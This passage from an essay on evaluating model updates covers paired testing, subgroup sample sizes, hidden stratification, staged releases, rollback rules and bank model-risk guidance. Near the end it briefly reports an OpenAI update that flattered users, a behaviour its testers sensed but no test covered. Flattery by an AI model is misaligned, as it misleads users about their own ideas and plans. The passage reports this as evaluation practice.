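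Van Calster and colleagues compare using a model with using none. Before recalibration, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women at the 10% threshold, including 414 of the 434 with cancer. Its net benefit, which weighs true positives against false ones, was 414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9 ≈ 0.443. Giving every woman the extensive operation would have scored 0.428. An update decision should include this baseline, because a candidate can outperform a poor deployed model and still be worse than treating everyone alike.

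Testing the candidate at one threshold may not be enough. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds for ADNEX from 5% to 40%, so the candidate's predicted risks need to be accurate across that range. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot of predicted against observed risk, with margins of error, to a statistical test of calibration. Such a test can miss a serious error in a small sample and flag a trivial one in a huge sample.

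Even a calibration plot needs many patients near the threshold to be reliable. If 400 patients have predicted risks close to 7.5% and 30 of them have the event, the observed rate is also 7.5%. But its standard error is √(0.075 × 0.925 / 400), or 1.3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 5% or as high as 10%.

### Subgroup results and their price

The team should set a non-inferiority margin for each group that matters, as Spotify does for each guardrail metric. Suppose the two models are equally accurate in a group, but 7% of answers change between right and wrong, about as many as when Dutta and colleagues compressed Llama 2. The margin is two percentage points. The test has a one-sided 5% error rate, which means that a candidate that really loses two points has a 5% chance of passing. To give the equally accurate candidate an 80% chance of passing, the team needs

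(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.07 / 0.02² ≈ 1,080 cases.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The 0.07 is the variance of the difference on a single case, which is +1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the deployed model is right, and 0 otherwise. Without pairing, two models with 90% accuracy would each need about 2,780 cases.

The team would have to collect about 21,600 cases at random to get 1,080 from a group that makes up 5% of the population. If the team can tell beforehand who belongs to the group, it can select those 1,080 cases directly. With yes-or-no outputs, an expert would have to decide which model is right only in the roughly 76 cases where the models disagree.

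Requiring a candidate to pass a separate test for each of several groups makes approval harder, just as adding guardrails does. If there are ten independent tests, each with 80% power, a candidate as accurate as the deployed model has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 97.8% power in each test.

| Requirement | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| Two-point margin, 80% power | 1,080 |
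| One-point margin, 80% power | 4,330 |
| Two-point margin, 80% chance that all ten groups pass | 2,340 |
| Two-point margin, 80% power, candidate really one point better | 480 |

If each of the ten groups is 5% of the population, a random sample would have to contain about 46,800 cases. As the last row shows, a candidate that improves on the incumbent in every group is much easier to approve than one that only matches it, so the updates that need the most evidence are those that bring little benefit to the groups concerned.

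A team can also test fewer than ten groups. It can choose those where it has reason to expect trouble, such as groups whose inputs the update changes, and look at the rest without requiring a firm result.

### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

A team can test a model only on the groups it can identify. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when an important group has no label. In one example, a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays had an overall AUC of 0.87. But many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

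The model was therefore weakest for the patients who most needed a diagnosis. The data recorded whether a patient had a collapsed lung but not whether anyone had already treated it, so breaking down the results by age or sex would not have revealed the problem.

An update can improve a model's overall score while making it worse at detecting cases it already detects poorly. Suppose 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a chest drain. The update raises the detection rate from 90% to 93% among patients with a drain but lowers it from 60% to 52% among those without one. Overall sensitivity still rises from 84.0% to 84.8%.

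Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find hidden groups. In the first, experts list the groups that matter and label the test set accordingly. This is reliable but slow, and it finds only the groups they think of. In the second, someone reads the model's errors and looks for a pattern. In the third, software clusters cases that the model represents similarly, and an expert examines any cluster with many errors. Clustering takes little work, but it will miss a group that the model does not represent as distinct.

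Updates make the second method easier because the new errors give reviewers a short, relevant set of cases to read. In the example, among 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, the new model misses at least 16 untreated patients whom the old model diagnosed correctly. If a radiologist reads the new misses and finds that most of the patients have no drain, the team has found the hidden group and can collect more such cases for testing. But this works only if the test set includes these patients. A hospital that tests only on patients from its specialist ward won't learn how the model performs in the emergency department.

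### Weighing new errors and testing behaviour

Reading the new errors also lets a team weigh them by the harm they do, and a single weight for all of them may be too crude. Suppose a new text-recognition model corrects 600 errors in a finance department's receipts and makes 200 new ones. Of the new errors, 180 are in descriptions, and each matters as much as one correction. The other 20 are in suppliers' names or amounts, and each does 50 times as much harm. The new model is ahead by 400 on a simple count but behind by 580 on a weighted one (600 − 180 − 20 × 50). The update would break even if each serious error counted 21 times as much as a correction, so the team only has to decide whether the true weight is above or below 21, ideally before it knows which answer favours the new model.

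A test of correct answers misses some changes in a model's behaviour. For a language model, the team should also test the behaviours the surrounding product depends on, such as returning only code, admitting when a file is missing, or telling a user that a plan is bad. It should send both versions the same requests several times, because a difference in a single run may be due to chance.

A model that handles 300 test requests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, since a model with that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰). In software that makes 10,000 requests a day, that rate would mean 100 daily failures. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 requests without a failure.

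People who know the incumbent model well can find problems that nobody thought to test. They can work through stored cases with the candidate's advice, and the team can compare their decisions with those they make with the incumbent's advice. OCC (2011) guidance also suggests recording how often staff override a model and whether the overrides improve the result. If experienced staff override most of the candidate's new errors, the update may be safe for them to use, and the main concern is the new errors they accept.

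### A silent trial and a staged release

In a silent trial, the candidate model receives live inputs and the team records its outputs, but only the deployed model's outputs affect anyone. This exposes problems that a clean test set misses, such as missing fields, slow responses and kinds of requests absent from stored data. It also shows how often the two models disagree on live inputs.

But a silent trial can't show how people respond to the candidate, because they never see it. It also can't reveal outcomes that depend on the decision, such as whether an applicant the incumbent rejected would have repaid. According to the FDIC, lenders make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved, because lending to them just to improve a model would cost too much. That is true of mortgages, but a credit card company could give 500 rejected applicants a limit of $1,000 each. If 8% defaulted,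 it would lose at most about $40,000, which may be worth paying for evidence it can't get any other way.

A staged release first uses the candidate for real decisions about a small part of the population. Banks call a version of this champion–challenger testing. The FDIC's manual describes lenders that try a challenger strategy on some accounts and keep the existing champion on the rest. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*, a page from a company that sells decision software to lenders, recommends trying the challenger on a small subset to limit any harm and running the test long enough to reach a significant result.

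Limiting how many customers the challenger affects conflicts with testing it quickly. Suppose 4% of a lender's accounts default, and the lender wants to rule out an increase of one percentage point, with the same 5% error rate and 80% power as before. Each account now gets only one model, so pairing cannot reduce the sample size. An equal split needs about 4,750 accounts for each model, or 9,500 in all. If the challenger gets only 5% of accounts, it needs about 2,500, but the whole test needs about 50,000 and takes about five times as long.

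The team should write the rollback rule before the release begins. It should specify which measures would trigger a return to the incumbent, how much change in each is acceptable, and who may order the rollback at night or on a weekend. It must also cover everything that changed along with the model, such as a decision threshold. For example, if American doctors went back to the old heart equations but kept the new 5% threshold, 8.7 million more adults would qualify for statins than before either change.

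A rollback rule needs an early signal when outcomes take a long time to appear. The 2011 guidance recommended "early warning" measures for models with long horizons, in addition to the eventual comparison with outcomes. A mortgage lender can use missed first payments to detect some problems within months, but not those that appear only when house prices fall.

### What American bank supervisors expect

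US bank supervisors used to recommend the paired comparison explicitly. The 2011 guidance from the OCC and the Federal Reserve called it "parallel outcomes analysis". A bank that adjusted a model was supposed to test both the original and adjusted versions against actual outcomes. If the adjusted version did not do better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the original. The guidance recommended a range of tests, without specifying a measure of "better", because each test has weaknesses. It noted that some tests are good at checking how a model ranks cases and others at checking the accuracy of its forecasts.

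The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of 17 April, rescinded that guidance. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued its replacement, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It says banks should generally validate a model before first using it and should compare its outputs with real outcomes. It does not mention testing the old and new versions side by side.

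The new guidance is also explicitly voluntary. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that replaces a credit model can meet every principle in the guidance by showing that the new model performs as intended, without showing that it is better than the current one.

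Generative AI falls outside the April guidance. An opinion article in American Banker agreed that the old framework did not fit language models but argued that removing it without a replacement was risky. In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework suggests that controls should depend more on the consequences of failure than on technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

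Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no requirements, but the law firm's summary lists several ideas that suit model updates. A bank may reassess a use of AI after a material change, consider whether its decisions are reversible, and monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

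### The cost of waiting

The strongest argument against more testing is that the incumbent goes on making mistakes in the meantime. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases a month and a new version would stay in use for two years. There is a 90% chance that the new version makes 200 fewer errors a month, and a 10% chance that it makes 300 more. These are the average numbers of errors avoided over the two years under four policies, if a test always gives the right answer:

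| Policy | Errors avoided |
|---|---|
| Release at once; nobody notices a bad update | 3,600 |
| Test for two months, then decide | 3,960 |
| Test for six months, then decide | 3,240 |
| Release at once; withdraw a bad update after a month | 4,290 |

A test is worth up to four months of delay if nobody would notice a bad update, but even a two-month test does more harm than good if users would expose the bad update within a month and the company could withdraw it. A search engine and a mortgage lender should therefore treat the same candidate differently, even if its chance of being bad is the same.

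The calculation counts every error equally, which favours speed. If one of the extra errors might kill someone, a month of them could outweigh two years of small improvements. The calculation also assumes that the team must choose between the candidate and an unchanged incumbent, but a team can often improve the incumbent while testing the candidate. The FDIC's manual describes adjusting the cut-off score as one of the most common and easiest ways for a bank to bring losses back to its target when a model deteriorates.

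The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may require a bank to use a model before validation is complete, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until then. This exception would suit a replacement for a fraud model that misses a new kind of theft. The exception is easier to abuse if the team that wants the update also decides what is urgent.

### Selective reporting and small groups

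More tests make it easier for an update's supporters to pick a favourable result, as Bing's teams were tempted to do, and for its opponents to pick an unfavourable one. If someone checks 40 independent subgroups at the 5% level, an update that changes nothing has an 87% chance of showing a significant fall in at least one. A rule that blocked updates for any significant fall would therefore reject most harmless candidates.

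Listing the groups, measures and margins before anyone sees the results deals with most of this. The team should still look beyond the list, because hidden groups won't be on it, but they should test any unexpected finding on fresh cases. A false alarm has only about a 5% chance of appearing again, while a sizable real loss will probably reappear. The developers must not have seen the fresh cases either, or they could tune the candidate until it passes.

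Some groups have too few cases for this. With 60 cases and 7% of answers changing between right and wrong, the standard error is √(0.07 / 60), or 3.4 points. Even if the two models were equally accurate on those 60 cases, the team could rule out only a loss of more than 5.6 points. A hospital that sees five such patients a month would need 18 years to collect 1,080 cases.

Hospitals can pool their cases, and a manufacturer can combine results from successive updates if the updates are similar. Statisticians can combine a small group's result with the result for everyone else, which gives a more precise estimate. But that method assumes that the group probably resembles the rest, and the team is trying to find out whether it does. Experts can also write difficult cases for the group to test whether the candidate makes a particular mistake, but these cases don't measure how often it would do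 so in practice.

If the doubt remains, the team can keep the incumbent for that group and use the candidate for everyone else, since waiting for firm evidence before updating anyone would often mean never updating. This is practical when the group is easy to recognise, but it requires maintaining a second model. It may also deprive the group of an improvement, so the arrangement should have an end date.

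### Vetoes, weights and written judgement

The decision to replace a model can depend on how the results are combined. Suppose a candidate gains two points of accuracy for 95% of users and loses three for the other 5%. A rule against any group losing more than two points would reject it. A weighted total would approve it, because the gain is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points and the loss is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. To reverse that result, an error in the small group would have to count at least 12.7 times as much as one elsewhere.

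Few people would choose a weight of 12.7 if asked directly, yet many would support the veto. They may be inconsistent, or they may think that the small group has a claim not to lose much, whatever others gain. A veto is suitable for protecting such a claim, and for preventing irreversible harm or harm to people who get none of the benefit. But every veto needs enough cases to test it, and the ten-group calculation shows how quickly a long list of vetoes blocks good updates.

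Weights are better for losses that can offset each other, such as slightly slower responses against slightly better ones, or errors that cost the same finance department different amounts. To set them, a team has to state how much each thing matters. They also need less data than separate tests, because only the total has to be precise. Their weakness is that a large enough gain can outweigh any loss, including one the team would never knowingly have accepted.

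Vetoes and weights can't account for a problem that nobody included in them. OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering update was slightly off, but the plan had no veto or weight for flattery. A written judgement can consider such evidence. The person who decides records the results, the objections, why they accepted or rejected those objections, and what would change the decision. This record makes awkward results harder to ignore and helps people see later whose judgement was good.

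Judgement is also the easiest of the three to distort, since a manager who wants to launch can usually find a reason to. The April guidance recommends "effective challenge", which means review by people with enough expertise to see a problem (as OpenAI's testers had), enough independence to report it and enough standing to change the outcome.

For most updates, a sensible approach would use a few vetoes for serious or irreversible harm, a weighted total for everything else, and a written reason for any departure from the result. Everyone in the organisation should be able to read that reason, and it should come from someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch.
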